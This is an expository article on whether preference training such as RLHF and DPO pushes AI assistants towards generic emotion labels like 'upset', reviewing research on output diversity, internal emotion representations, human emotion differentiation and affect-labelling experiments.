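# Whether preference training makes AI assistants lose fine emotional distinctions

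## What would count as losing an emotional distinction

Developers train AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude partly through preference training, in which people or other models compare or rate replies and the developers adjust the assistant towards the replies that did well. When someone writes to an assistant about a personal trouble, the reply often names a feeling. The word may be a generic label that fits many situations, such as "upset" or "overwhelmed", or a narrower one, such as "humiliated" or "let down". Several studies have found that assistants' output becomes more uniform during training, but few experiments have tested directly whether preference training also pushes assistants towards generic labels where a narrower word would fit the person better.

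Suppose four people write to the same assistant on the same evening.

- Humiliated by a manager: "My manager went through my mistakes in front of the whole team this morning. A couple of people laughed."
- Disappointed over a promotion: "I worked towards that promotion for two years. Today they gave it to someone else."
- Guilty about a birthday: "I forgot my sister's birthday. She'd kept the evening free for me."
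- Lonely after a move: "I moved here in March and I still eat dinner alone every night."

The reply "That sounds really hard. It makes sense that you're upset, and I'm here if you want to talk" would suit all four. The reply "Being picked apart while your colleagues watch is humiliating" would suit only the person with the manager.

A reply can repeat the facts of a message without distinguishing the emotion. "I'm so sorry about the promotion, you must be really upset" fits only one of the four people, the one who lost a promotion, but it would fit equally well if that person felt cheated or ashamed. Specificity here means how much a reply's wording depends on which emotion the person has. A specific reply would fit a neighbouring emotion less well. A generic label is sometimes appropriate. The message about eating alone could come from someone homesick or bored, so a broad word or a question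 may be more honest.

### How an assistant is made

Training begins with a base model, which has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. It continues the text it is given and does not reliably answer questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of a base model that follows a question about the capital of France with more questions about capitals. Given the message about the manager, a base model might continue the employee's story.

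Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes next. It trains the model to imitate example replies one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, after which the model responds with answers.

Preference training follows, and it has two common forms. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect pairs of replies to the same message with a verdict on which is better. They fit a reward model to these verdicts, so that it gives any reply a score meant to predict how raters would judge it. The assistant then generates replies, the reward model scores them, and the training makes high-scoring replies more probable. Because the score only approximates what people want, developers usually subtract a cost for drifting too far, the KL penalty. The training maximises

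average reward − β × KL(assistant ‖ reference model)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the assistant's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, normally the model as it stood after SFT. A large β keeps the assistant close to that starting point, and a small β leaves it freer to chase the score. Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. It works on the pairs themselves and raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one, again measured against the reference model.

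In the standard version of either method, raters judge the whole reply. A rater who picks a reply because it is warm and well organised also unintentionally favours whatever emotion word it contains. Lambert reports that in most of the popular datasets for DPO and similar methods, the rater is now a strong model judging other models' replies rather than a person.

Many developers also train on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code. This is not preference training, so comparing a base model with a finished assistant mixes the effects of several training stages.

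Lambert treats preference training as largely a matter of style, using the example of someone "panicking" about a presentation the next day. The warmer of two sample replies begins "That sounds really stressful". Overwork and moving house are also stressful, so the reply replaces a narrow word with a broader one. This textbook example illustrates tone and is not evidence of what training does, but it shows how easily a broader word passes as the supportive choice.

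### Emotion differentiation describes people

Psychologists study a human counterpart of specificity called emotion differentiation, or emotional granularity, which is a person's tendency to experience and report distinct emotions as distinct. *Emotion Differentiation and Youth Mental Health* (Nook, 2021) describes the usual measure. Participants rate how strongly they feel several emotions, either day after day or in response to a series of pictures, and researchers calculate how closely the ratings correlate. A higher correlation means lower differentiation. For example, someone whose fear, anger and sadness all rise on bad days and fall on better ones has low differentiation, while someone whose anger rises on one day and whose sadness rises on another has high differentiation.

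Applying this to an assistant is an analogy. The psychological score describes people rating their own feelings over many occasions, while an assistant names someone else's feeling from a few sentences. The analogy is about word use and doesn't require the assistant to feel anything. An assistant that answers "upset" to all four people in the example uses its vocabulary much as a person with low differentiation uses the rating scales.

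People with higher emotional differentiation tend to have better mental health, according to the research that Nook reviews, but that finding is about how people understand their own feelings. Whether it helps to receive the precise word from another person or a machine needs separate evidence. High scores can also be misleading. Children can score as high as adults without finer differentiation, because they tend to report one emotion at a time. An assistant could likewise score high on specificity without understanding feelings, for example by copying the emotion word that the user has just typed.

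### Four meanings of "collapse"

Researchers often describe the narrowing of a model's output as "collapse". For emotional replies, it could mean a loss of variety, specificity, or intensity, or a loss of the model's internal distinction between emotions.

Variety is how much replies differ from one another, whether or not the differences reflect the person's situation. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) measured it in two ways in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. For per-input diversity, they drew 16 replies to each of 500 inputs and calculated how much the 16 differed from each other. For across-input diversity, they took one reply per input and calculated how much those replies differed. Compared with SFT, RLHF reduced per-input diversity substantially and across-input diversity to a lesser extent. The tasks were summarising and following instructions,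 with no special focus on emotion.

Four invented assistants illustrate the difference between across-input diversity and specificity, which are easy to confuse. The table lists only the emotion word from each of three replies to the same message.

| Assistant | To the humiliated employee | To the guilty sibling | Variety for one message | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | upset, upset, upset | upset, upset, upset | none | none |
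| B | humiliated, humiliated, humiliated | guilty, guilty, guilty | none | full |
| C | upset, hurt, overwhelmed | overwhelmed, upset, hurt | high | none |
| D | humiliated, mortified, shown up | guilty, remorseful, conscience-stricken | high | full |

Assistant B always gives the one right word. Measured by per-input diversity, its emotion vocabulary has collapsed completely, but no user has lost anything. Assistant C picks its words at random, so its replies vary from person to person for reasons unrelated to the people. B and C would score similarly on across-input diversity.

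Writing about language models in general, Dhingra (2026) argues in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* that the value of variety depends on the task. On this account, replies in open-ended dialogue should differ between users but stay consistent for any one user, which is roughly how assistant B behaves.

A model's wording can become more varied while its meaning becomes less varied. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed Olmo 3, a family of openly released models, through its training stages. On a story-writing task, one line of these models rose from 0.23 to 0.80 on a measure of varied wording but fell from 0.54 to 0.20 on a measure of varied meaning. An assistant could similarly find a dozen new ways to say "you're having a hard time". Karouzos and colleagues also found that, on tasks with checkable answers, part of the drop in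 variety came from models giving fewer wrong answers. Likewise, if an early model sometimes calls the humiliated employee "excited" and a later one never does, the replies have become less varied but more accurate.

The intensity of an emotional description is separate from its specificity. "You must be absolutely devastated" is intense but would fit many losses, whereas "a little let down" is mild and fits rather few. Some words differ in both ways, as "humiliated" is stronger than "embarrassed" and also slightly different in meaning. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) compared the base and finished versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. It measured the model's internal activity, just before it began a reply, along directions that correspond to 171 emotion words. After training, activity was higher for words like "reflective"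 and "gloomy" and lower for words like "exuberant" and "spiteful". This is a shift in valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and arousal (how activated or calm it is), and a calmer assistant might still distinguish humiliation from guilt perfectly well.

The remaining possibility is that the distinction disappears inside the model, so that nothing in its internal activity separates the humiliated employee from the guilty sibling. A broad word in the output does not establish this. In *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations*, Iyer, Koyejo and Shani (2026) asked a small Llama model to identify the emotion in a compliment that human annotators had labelled "love", and it answered "Positive Emotional State". The model may have detected the emotion but produced a broader label, failed to map what it detected to the expected vocabulary, or detected nothing more specific than "positive".

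Iyer and colleagues used linear probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations to test what information they contain. In seven models, the clearest natural grouping of emotional sentences was a rough split into positive and negative, but the probes still recovered much of the finer information. This shows that a model can represent a distinction that its replies leave out, but not what instruction training changed, because all seven models had already been through it. Sofroniew and colleagues report a case close to the running example. A user who had forgotten a parent's birthday wrote only "I feel terrible", and although "terrible" is generic, the model's internal activity matched the direction for "guilty".

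### The user's feeling and the assistant's own

"That must have been humiliating" attributes an emotion to the user, while "I'm so sad to hear that" expresses one as the assistant's own, whether or not the assistant feels anything. *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support* (Sharma, Miner and colleagues, 2020) uses this distinction in a coding scheme for about 10,000 replies that people wrote to one another on support forums. In a reply to someone about to have an anxiety attack, "I feel really sad for you" is coded as an emotional reaction and "This must be terrifying" as an interpretation. The scheme also grades strength, so "I understand how you feel" is a weak interpretation because the writer doesn't say what they understood.

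A strong interpretation in this scheme need not be specific, though. Sharma and colleagues also count "That must be terrible" as strong, and that sentence could apply to all four people in the running example. A model could therefore score well on this kind of empathy measure and still fail to distinguish between feelings.

Models seem to represent the emotion they express separately from the emotion they attribute to the user. Sofroniew and colleagues found one set of internal directions for the emotions of whoever is speaking and another, almost unrelated set for those of the other party. Activity along the direction for "loving" rose at the start of the reply in all eight of their test scenarios, whether the user was afraid, bored or newly fired. An assistant that sounds equally warm to everybody may still attribute different emotions to different users, so evidence about tone bears only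 indirectly on specificity. *Gemma Needs Help* (Soligo and colleagues, 2026) is also indirect evidence, because it compares base models with their instruction-trained versions but measures the distress that the models themselves expressed.

### What a decisive test would compare

The test needs messages that differ only in a neighbouring emotion. The four messages in the running example are unsuitable because replies to them can differ just by mentioning a promotion or a birthday. A better pair keeps almost everything fixed: "My manager went through my mistake in front of the whole team, and people laughed", and "My manager went through my mistake in front of the whole team, and a colleague took the blame for it." The first user probably feels humiliation and the second guilt, but neither message names the feeling, so the assistant can't copy the word. This is a demanding pair. When Iyer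 and colleagues ranked 378 pairs of emotions by how often models grouped them together, the related pair of embarrassment and remorse ranked in the top seven for every model. Because a reply could still separate the two messages by mentioning the laughter, only the words that attribute a feeling to the user should count towards the result.

It also needs the same model immediately before and after preference training. Those versions are public for Olmo 3, and Karouzos and colleagues had checkpoints after SFT, DPO and a final stage of reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. None of their 15 tasks tests replies to people in distress. Their results also suggest that testing one model line would not be enough. DPO removed 23 per cent of the base model's variety of meaning in one line and only 4 per cent in another, where SFT had already removed most of it.

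Including the base model would show which emotional distinctions were there at the start, but a base model may not answer at all. Soligo and colleagues avoided this problem by supplying the opening of a reply and letting each model continue it. For emotional specificity, the opening could be "It sounds like you're feeling". That guarantees an emotion word from every model, but it hides whether the model would have named a feeling unprompted.

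Comparing several replies to each message makes it easy to tell the possible results apart. If the SFT version writes "humiliated" to one person and "guilty" to the other, and the version after DPO writes "upset" to both, preference training has removed a distinction from the replies. Probes could then show whether the model still represents it internally. If the later version uses the right word for each person but repeats it in every reply, the replies have become less varied but still make the distinction. If both versions write "upset" to both people, the generic label predates preference training and comes from the example replies or the base model.

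## Whether people who name feelings precisely fare better

An assistant that described everyone as "upset" would do its users little harm if precise emotion words made no difference to them. Since 2001, psychologists have studied the related question of whether people who distinguish between their own negative feelings cope better than people whose negative feelings all rise and fall together. On the whole they do, but the difference is small, and part of it disappears once researchers control for how bad people feel on average.

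### How researchers score emotion differentiation

Researchers often ask people to rate their emotions several times a day for one to four weeks. Suppose Maya and Tom each rate their anger and sadness from 1 to 7 on four occasions.

| | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Thursday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya's anger | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Maya's sadness | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Tom's anger | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
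| Tom's sadness | 3 | 7 | 1 | 5 |

Maya always rates her sadness and anger the same, so the second rating adds no information. Tom's sadness can't be predicted from his anger. On Tuesday he is very sad and mildly angry, and on Wednesday he is fairly angry and hardly sad.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) expresses this contrast as a number. In one common version,

ICC = (B − W) / (B + (k − 1) × W)

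where k is the number of emotions. B is the variation between occasions: the variance of the person's average rating from one occasion to the next, multiplied by k. W is the variation that remains within occasions, after allowing for one emotion running higher than another overall. For Maya, B is 13.3 and W is 0, so the ICC is 1, which means no differentiation. Tom's averages for the four days are 2, 5, 3 and 6. His B and W are both 6.7, so the ICC is 0, which means full differentiation. Researchers usually subtract the ICC from 1 so that a higher score means more differentiation.

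The formula has several versions, which can give different results for the same diary. If someone rates anger 1, 2, 3, 4 and sadness 4, 5, 6, 7, the two emotions rise by the same amount each time, so the "consistency" version above gives 1. The "absolute agreement" version also counts the constant three-point gap between the emotions and gives 0.27. Researchers can also calculate the ICC for a single rating or for the average of all the ratings. With ten emotions, a single-rating ICC of 0.5 corresponds to an average-rating ICC of 0.91. Ecker, Ottenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Procedure Matter?*, point out that papers often don't report whether they used the single-rating or the average version.

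An ICC can also fall below 0. If Tom's sadness had dropped by exactly as much as his anger rose, his ICC would have been −1. A negative value may reflect very fine differentiation or chance. Some researchers discard negative values, some set them to 0 and some keep them.

The score has two limits that matter for the comparison with assistants. It doesn't measure whether a rating suits the situation, so someone who ticked boxes at random could also score close to full differentiation, like the invented assistant that picked its emotion words at random. Participants also don't have to find words themselves, because they rate words that the researchers supply. Psychologists commonly assume that people with low scores describe their feelings in general terms such as "bad" and seldom use words like "anger", but Thompson, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Emotion Differentiation in Current and Remitted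 Major Depressive Disorder*, treated that assumption as still to be explored. A low score is therefore not direct evidence that a person says "upset" where others would say "humiliated".

Different ways of collecting the ratings give scores that agree only weakly. In *Emotion differentiation dissected* (Erbas, Ceulemans and colleagues, 2019), one group of people completed both a laboratory task and a week of ratings in daily life, and their two sets of scores correlated at .22.

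### The benefits that go with a high score

Kashdan, Barrett and McKnight collected the favourable findings in a much-cited review, *Unpacking Emotion Differentiation* (2015). They report that people who distinguish more finely between their emotions are less likely to respond to intense distress with binge drinking, aggression or self-injury, and have less severe anxiety and depressive disorders. The usual explanation is that identifying a specific emotion gives people more information about what to do. Someone who recognises that their bad feeling is guilt, for example, can apologise.

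Pooled results suggest these benefits are modest. In *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of the Association Between Complexity of Emotion*, O'Toole, Renna and colleagues (2019) combined 27 studies of people's physical, mental and behavioural responses to situations. Most of the studies measured differentiation as a stable trait, and the average correlations ranged from .06 to .15. At .15, about 55 of every 100 people in the more differentiating half would also be in the better-adapted half, compared with 50 by chance. At .06, the figure is 52. A later meta-analysis by Seah and Coifman, on harmful behaviour such as aggression and avoidance, also found a small association.

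Individual studies of depression tend to find somewhat larger correlations. In *Depressive symptoms and deficits in stress-reactive negative, positive, and within-emotion-category differentiation*, Willroth, Flett and Mauss (2020) asked 220 adults from the Denver area to keep a diary for 14 days. Each evening, participants recalled the day's most stressful event and rated how strongly they had felt eleven negative and five positive emotions during it. Those with more depressive symptoms differentiated less between negative emotions (r = −.26). Differentiation between positive emotions was not reliably linked to depressive symptoms (r = .07).

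Thompson and colleagues compared 215 people who were currently depressed, had recovered from depression or had never had it. Both the depressed and the recovered groups differentiated between their emotions less than the never-depressed group did. Poor differentiation may therefore outlast an episode of depression or come before it, but comparing groups can't show which.

Findings in young people are less consistent. *Emotion Differentiation and Youth Mental Health* reviews six studies that tested for a link between differentiation and mental health. Four of the studies found one, but only four of the ten tests across all six were significant, all of them for negative emotions. In the largest study, of 401 teenagers, differentiation predicted how symptoms developed over a year, but not after the researchers controlled for average negative mood.

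None of those studies included children much younger than 14. *Changes in emotional granularity under a population-level stressor predict social anxiety* (2026) reports on 140 adolescents with an average age just under 12. They rated their emotions daily for three to four weeks before the COVID-19 pandemic, again in its acute phase, and again a year later. Their differentiation of negative emotions fell in the acute phase and then rose. Adolescents whose scores fell further and recovered less had more social anxiety and depressive symptoms at the end, and the link with social anxiety was stronger. Following the same people over time is better than comparing them once, but the pandemic could have disturbed both their differentiation and their mental health.

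### Differentiation under stress

Many psychologists expect emotion differentiation to help most when feelings are intense. Lischetzke and colleagues make this argument in *Negative Emotion Differentiation Attenuates the Within-Person Indirect Effect of Daily Stress* (2021), to show why the trait shouldn't be dismissed for its small average effects. On this view, a correlation across all situations mixes occasions when precision matters with many when there is little to regulate.

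Ecker and colleagues count five earlier studies that tested in daily life whether stress worsens mood less in people with high scores than in other people. Four found that it does. One of the four followed 233 adolescents. Among those with low scores, the ones who had been through more stressful events had more symptoms of depression a year and a half later, while among those with high scores, stress had no significant relation to later symptoms. In the study of 401 teenagers, however, differentiation did not reduce the effect of stressful events on how symptoms developed.

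Ecker and colleagues then examined how much such results depend on routine choices in preparing the data. They identified six choices, including which version of the ICC to use, what to do with negative values and how many missed questionnaires to tolerate. The options combine into 192 defensible ways to run the same analysis, and they ran all of them on three German datasets. They split the largest dataset in two because half of its participants had answered certain questions on sliders.

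| Dataset | People | Significant links with lower depression, of 192 | Range of correlations with depression | Significant buffering of stress, of 192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–24, five-point scales | 406 in both groups together | 182 | −.53 to −.08 | 2 |
| 2023–24, sliders | (as above) | 68 | −.30 to .08 | 0 |
| 2020 | 327 | 15 | −.13 to .04 | 117 |
| 2021 | 163 | 72 | −.24 to .09 | 192 |

These counts show that a research team could have published a clear link with depression, or none, from the same participants, depending on which analysis it chose. They are not the odds that an effect is real, since all the analyses in a row reuse the same data. The gap between the top two rows is especially hard to explain. Everyone in that study rated the emotions themselves on identical scales, and the two groups didn't differ noticeably in age, depression or average mood, yet 95 per cent of the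 analyses found the expected link in one group and 35 per cent in the other.

Buffering appeared in every analysis of the 2021 data. This may be because the researchers measured stress by its effect on how pleasant people felt, whereas in the other datasets they measured how calm people felt. But buffering accounted for at most 2 per cent of the moment-to-moment variation in a person's mood.

### Which distinctions go with well-being

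A single score for "differentiation" can hide the fact that people may be good at some distinctions and poor at others. Someone may easily tell anger from sadness, which belong to different families of emotion, but use "angry" and "irritated" interchangeably. Erbas and colleagues measured these abilities separately in six datasets and correlated each with depression, self-esteem and how clearly people felt they understood their emotions. People differentiated most between families and least within them. The index calculated across all the emotions, which covers both kinds of distinction, was most strongly related to well-being.

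This suggests that a test of assistants should include both close and distant emotions. "Upset" blurs both distinctions, since it could mean anger, sadness, or any shade of either. An assistant could reliably make the broad distinction between anger and sadness without ever choosing between "angry" and "irritated".

Willroth and colleagues examined differentiation within each family of emotions separately. For each family, the table gives the correlation between differentiation and depressive symptoms, then the standardised coefficient after adjusting for how intensely people felt those emotions. A negative number means that people with more symptoms differentiated less.

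| Words rated | Correlation | After allowing for intensity |
|---|---|---|
| sad, hopeless | −.33 | −.23 |
| guilty, ashamed | −.29 | −.14 (not significant) |
| angry, hostile, irritable | −.19 | −.07 (not significant) |
| distressed, anxious, nervous, worried | .11 (not significant) | −.04 (not significant) |

Only differentiation within the sadness family met the study's strict threshold after the adjustment. When the team analyzed all the scores together, it accounted for the link between depression and differentiation among negative emotions overall. The four family scores correlated only weakly with each other (.10 to .23), so differentiation looks more like several loosely related habits than one general skill.

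The finding about sadness rests on two words, one of which, "hopeless", is itself close to a symptom of depression. Erbas and colleagues had found a much weaker correlation for that family (−.09) in the laboratory, using "sad", "unhappy", "depressed" and "lonely". Their average score within families had no link with depression. The evidence gives some reason to care whether a reply says "sad" or "hopeless", but it doesn't provide a ranked list of distinctions that an assistant must keep. Guilt and shame, which are close to the guilt and humiliation in the paired test messages described earlier, fall in the middle, where the evidence is uncertain.

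### Using many emotion words is something else

DeLap and colleagues (2025) tested whether people with a large emotional vocabulary also differentiate emotions well. They studied 241 adolescents aged 14 to 17, according to Simply Psychology's summary of the study, *Emotion vocabulary, emotion differentiation, and depression among adolescents*. The researchers interviewed the adolescents about stressful events and used software to measure how varied their emotion words were. They calculated differentiation separately, from ratings the adolescents made four times a day for a week.

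The adolescents who used a wider range of negative words differentiated slightly less between emotions (r = −.19). They also had more symptoms of depression (a standardised coefficient of .21), while those who differentiated more had fewer (−.28). Each measure predicted depression even with the other in the model. Two earlier studies also linked larger negative vocabularies to more depressive symptoms.

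DeLap and colleagues' explanation is that a person who knows exactly what they feel needs only one word for it. Someone who says they were sad, angry, scared and disgusted may be searching for the right description. A simpler possibility is that adolescents with harder lives have more to describe in an interview about stress and are also more likely to be depressed.

Either way, the result shows that variety and specificity are different things in people, as they were in the replies of the four invented assistants. The number of distinct emotion words in an assistant's replies would therefore be a poor measure of specificity.

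Knowing what emotion words mean seems to be different from using many of them. *Links Between Emotion Word, Usage, Understanding, Accuracy, and Emotion Dysregulation* (Fugate, Gendron and Hoemann, 2024) combined six studies in which people rated how often they used certain precise emotion words and how well they understood them, then tried to pick the right definition for each. People who understood the words better, by their own account or on the test, reported less difficulty regulating their emotions. This remained true after the researchers accounted for how finely people believed they distinguished between their emotions.

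That last control was a questionnaire, and according to *Emotion Differentiation and Youth Mental Health*, nobody has established that such questionnaires measure the same thing as the ICC. So Fugate and colleagues' result doesn't show that word knowledge matters beyond differentiation as most of the other studies define it. It gives some support to the idea that the meanings of words are useful to people, and an assistant's word choice could in principle convey those meanings.

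### The overlap with average mood

The most serious criticism of this research is that the score may largely reflect average mood. *Complex affect dynamic measures add limited information to the prediction of psychological well-being* (Dejonckheere, Mestdagh and colleagues, 2019) pooled 15 studies with 1,777 participants and compared 16 ways of summarising a person's emotional ups and downs, including the ICC and average mood. On its own, differentiation of negative emotions predicted depressive symptoms reasonably well, but it added no significant predictive power once average mood was accounted for.

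The team also used a statistical procedure to choose the best predictors, then tested them on people whose data it had not used. The predictors explained 22 per cent of the differences in depressive symptoms when the procedure could choose only from average positive and negative mood. They explained 20 per cent when it could choose from all 16 measures, because the extra measures mostly added noise.

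Some of the overlap follows from how the ICC is calculated. Suppose two people separate anger from sadness equally well, so that each person's ratings within a day scatter with a variance of 1. The first person's overall level of bad feeling varies across days with a variance of 1, which gives an expected ICC of 1 / (1 + 1), or 0.5. The second person has some terrible days, so their overall level has a variance of 9 and their expected ICC is 9 / (9 + 1), or 0.9. The second person therefore looks far less differentiated, although they tell the two emotions apart just as well. Average mood also affects the ICC, because most people rate negative emotions near the bottom of the scale, where ratings have little room to move, so those who feel worse on average usually vary more.

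A newer study reached a similar conclusion across a wider set of outcomes. In *Do complex affect dynamics improve predictions of psychological and behavioral outcomes?*, 314 adults rated their emotions once a day for 28 days, and the researchers tried to predict 117 outcomes from questionnaires and daily reports. No complex measure, including the ICC, improved predictions by more than 5.3 per cent over those based on the average and spread of people's moods.

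In some studies, the link between differentiation and faring better survives the adjustment. Willroth and colleagues' correlation of −.26 shrank to a coefficient of −.16 when they adjusted for the intensity of negative emotion, but it remained significant. Lazarus and Fisher (2021), in *Negative Emotion Differentiation Predicts Psychotherapy Outcome*, adjusted for both the average and the variability of mood in a sample of only 32 patients. They still found that patients who differentiated more reported greater improvement after cognitive behavioural therapy, except in anxiety. Ecker and colleagues found that controlling for average negative emotion barely changed their results on whether differentiation buffers stress. For depression, the same control weakened most of the links and reversed them in the 2020 dataset, where people who differentiated more were if anything more depressed.

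Adjusting for average mood is also problematic. Depression questionnaires largely measure low mood, so average mood is bound to predict their results well. If differentiation helps people by making their bad moods milder, removing average mood from the analysis also removes part of that benefit. Researchers cannot tell from statistics covering a single period whether mood is a factor they should correct for or the route by which differentiation works.

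On balance, the critics have the stronger case about depression in general, where the score adds little to knowing how bad someone usually feels. The claim about stress has held up better, although only one of Ecker and colleagues' datasets supported it regardless of the method of analysis.

### From a person's own ratings to a single reply

None of this research involves anyone receiving an emotion word from someone else, and most of it compares people with one another. Even if people who can tell humiliation from guilt cope better over the years, the employee whose manager went through their mistakes in front of the team might gain nothing from reading "humiliating" tonight. They may already know what they feel, or they may need practical advice more than a description.

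It is also unclear whether difficulty naming feelings precisely contributes to depression or results from it. Willroth and colleagues note that depression impairs working memory and the ability to recognise and verbalise emotions, so depression could be the cause. In that case, giving people more precise words would treat a symptom.

One experiment shows that people can at least learn to differentiate between emotions. In *From Knowledge to Differentiation*, participants who were taught about emotions differentiated more between negative ones afterwards, and the gain was still visible at a later measurement. A control group showed no significant change. The researchers describe the evidence on the direction of the link between differentiation and well-being as very limited, and better differentiation does not by itself mean that people feel better.

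From hour to hour, the pattern within one person may even be the opposite. *Emotion differentiation in adolescents* (Lo et al., 2025) combined five datasets, with 25,834 sets of ratings from 750 people aged 11 to 25. After participants differentiated their emotions more than usual, their negative emotions tended to increase and their positive emotions to decrease. They also showed less variety in how they managed their feelings, although in theory knowing a feeling precisely should help people adapt their response to it. Differentiation could still help in the long term, since facing a feeling can be unpleasant before it is useful. But the better mental health of people who differentiate well does not show that a precise reply will comfort the person who reads it.

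These moment-to-moment data are also observational. A bad event could both sharpen someone's sense of what they feel and make the rest of their afternoon worse. To learn how a word for a feeling affects people, researchers have to randomly assign who receives it, as they do in experiments where people name a feeling or have it named for them.

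## What experiments show about naming someone's feeling

Psychologists call putting a feeling into words "affect labelling". In a typical experiment, the researchers decide who labels a feeling and when, so the results are better evidence of cause and effect than correlations between emotion differentiation and well-being. Labelling often calms the body. Its effect on reported distress is less consistent, and it can make other ways of coping less effective. In most of these experiments, people label their own feelings, whereas an assistant supplies a word for someone else's.

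### Labelling one's own feelings

*Talking Cure Models* describes an early laboratory task by Lieberman and colleagues. Participants in a brain scanner looked at photographs of frightened and angry faces and chose the matching word from a pair such as "scared" and "angry". Activity fell in the amygdala, a brain region involved in processing emotion, and rose in a part of the prefrontal cortex that researchers associate with inhibition. But the participants were labelling a stranger's expression, and lower amygdala activity doesn't show that anyone felt better.

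Later studies added labelling to exposure therapy, which treats a fear by having people face it repeatedly. *Feelings into words* (Kircanski, Lieberman and Craske, 2012) tested this with people who were afraid of spiders. There were 88 participants, according to PsyPost's *That giant tarantula is terrifying, but I’ll touch it* (2012). During exposure to a live spider, one group labelled their feelings, another tried to think about the spider differently, a third distracted themselves and a fourth did the exposure alone. A week later, the researchers tested everyone with a different spider. The labelling group had a weaker skin conductance response, a measure of sweating, but reported as much fear as the others.

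Niles, Craske and colleagues (2015), in *Affect labeling enhances exposure effectiveness for public speaking anxiety*, found a similar mismatch between physical responses and self-reported fear. Their 100 participants gave ten one-minute speeches on each of two days. Before each speech, one group completed the sentence "I feel ___" with a word for anger, sadness or anxiety, or with "other", and then picked an outcome they feared, such as the audience laughing at them. The control group matched shapes. By the following week, skin conductance in the minute after a speech had fallen more steeply in the labelling group. Part of this difference came from rising baseline readings in the control group. The groups did not differ in arousal before a speech or in self-reported fear.

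Both studies also looked at which words people used. Kircanski and colleagues found that fear responses fell more in people who used more words for fear and anxiety. In the speaking study, people who chose more anxiety words sweated less before a speech a week later than people who chose few, but rated their anxiety about 1.5 points higher on a scale from 0 to 8. These results are suggestive because anxiety was the feeling the exposure was meant to treat. But participants chose their own words, so those who used many anxiety words may have differed from the rest in other ways. Participants also chose anxiety words only 36 per cent of the time, close to the third expected if they had picked at random among the three emotions, so the labels may not have described their feelings well.

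Other experiments have found that labelling also changes reported distress. In *The impact of affect labelling on responses to aversive flying-cues* (Azoum, Clark and Rock, 2018), 110 Australian adults imagined an unpleasant scenario about flying. Anxiety rose less among those who then labelled their emotions. In *Affect labeling* (Levy-Gigi and Shamay-Tsoory, 2022), 63 people looked at very unpleasant pictures and chose which of two labels better described their feeling. They reported less distress than when they only viewed the pictures, whether they chose at once or ten seconds later.

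The same team then showed 79 people mild and intense pictures. Labelling lowered distress at the intense pictures and raised it at the mild ones. If this carries over to conversation, saying "that must have been humiliating" might help someone after a terrible meeting but make a slightly awkward one feel worse. The effect also depends on the person. In *Incidental Emotion Regulation Deficits in Public Speaking Anxiety*, Niles and Craske found that labelling reduced distress in people without public speaking anxiety but not in those with it.

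All these experiments compare labelling with not labelling, so they can't show whether the label has to be right. A Vanderbilt thesis, *Affect labeling of discrete negative emotions as a mechanism of emotion regulation*, comes closer to testing this by comparing labels related to frightening, disgusting and sad images with unrelated ones. People reacted less to the images over time, but labelling didn't add to this effect, and in some cases the unrelated labels worked better than the related ones. This would make sense if labelling helps, when it does, by occupying people with a small verbal task, in which case a precise word would have no advantage over a vague one.

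### Naming a feeling before trying to change it

In *Emotion Naming Impedes Both Cognitive Reappraisal and Mindful Acceptance Strategies*, Nook, Satpute and Ochsner (2021) tested whether naming a feeling helps people then manage it. In their first study, 80 people looked at 24 unpleasant pictures twice and rated how each one made them feel. The second time, some participants just looked again, some said aloud the main emotion they felt, some silently made up a less upsetting story about the picture (a form of reappraisal), and the rest named their emotion and then made up such a story. The table gives the average change in unpleasant feeling between the two viewings, on a seven-point scale.

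| | Did not name the emotion | Named the emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Only looked | −0.06 | +0.03 |
| Reappraised the picture | −1.66 | −0.63 |

Naming alone made no significant difference. Naming before reappraisal removed about three-fifths of the benefit.

Part of the loss could have occurred because people who named an emotion had less of the 12 seconds left for reappraisal. A second study, with 60 people, gave naming and reappraisal separate six-second windows. Naming still weakened reappraisal, but only by about a quarter of a point. It also weakened mindful acceptance, in which people acknowledge a feeling and let it pass, by about the same amount.

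Nook and colleagues suggest that naming a feeling "crystallizes" it, drawing on the theory that people partly create an emotion by categorising a vaguer state. *Gradual positive and negative affect induction* illustrates the theory with a general sense that something isn't right, which becomes "I feel lonely" once the person has a word for it. Someone who has just said "disgusted" has settled on one interpretation of a picture and may find it harder to think of another. Nook and colleagues also consider that finding a word may take effort and leave people less motivated for the next task, and their experiments don't show which explanation is correct.

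If the first explanation is right, narrow words could have a bigger downside than broad ones. The word "humiliated" commits the employee in the running example to the view that colleagues looked down on them, while "upset" allows for the laughter having been nervous or about something else. This is an inference, because Nook and colleagues let participants use any emotion word and did not compare broad words with narrow ones. Even so, it would be a legitimate reason for an assistant to use a broad word while someone is still working out what happened.

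Not every study has found a drawback to naming feelings. Nook and colleagues cite an experiment by Fitzpatrick and colleagues in which healthy participants felt less bad after regulating their emotions if they had labelled the emotions first. The experiment used recorded stories instead of pictures and gave participants a list of labels. Choosing a word from a list may involve less elaboration than finding one unaided. A user who reads "humiliating" in a reply doesn't have to find the word either, so the drawback may be smaller for them.

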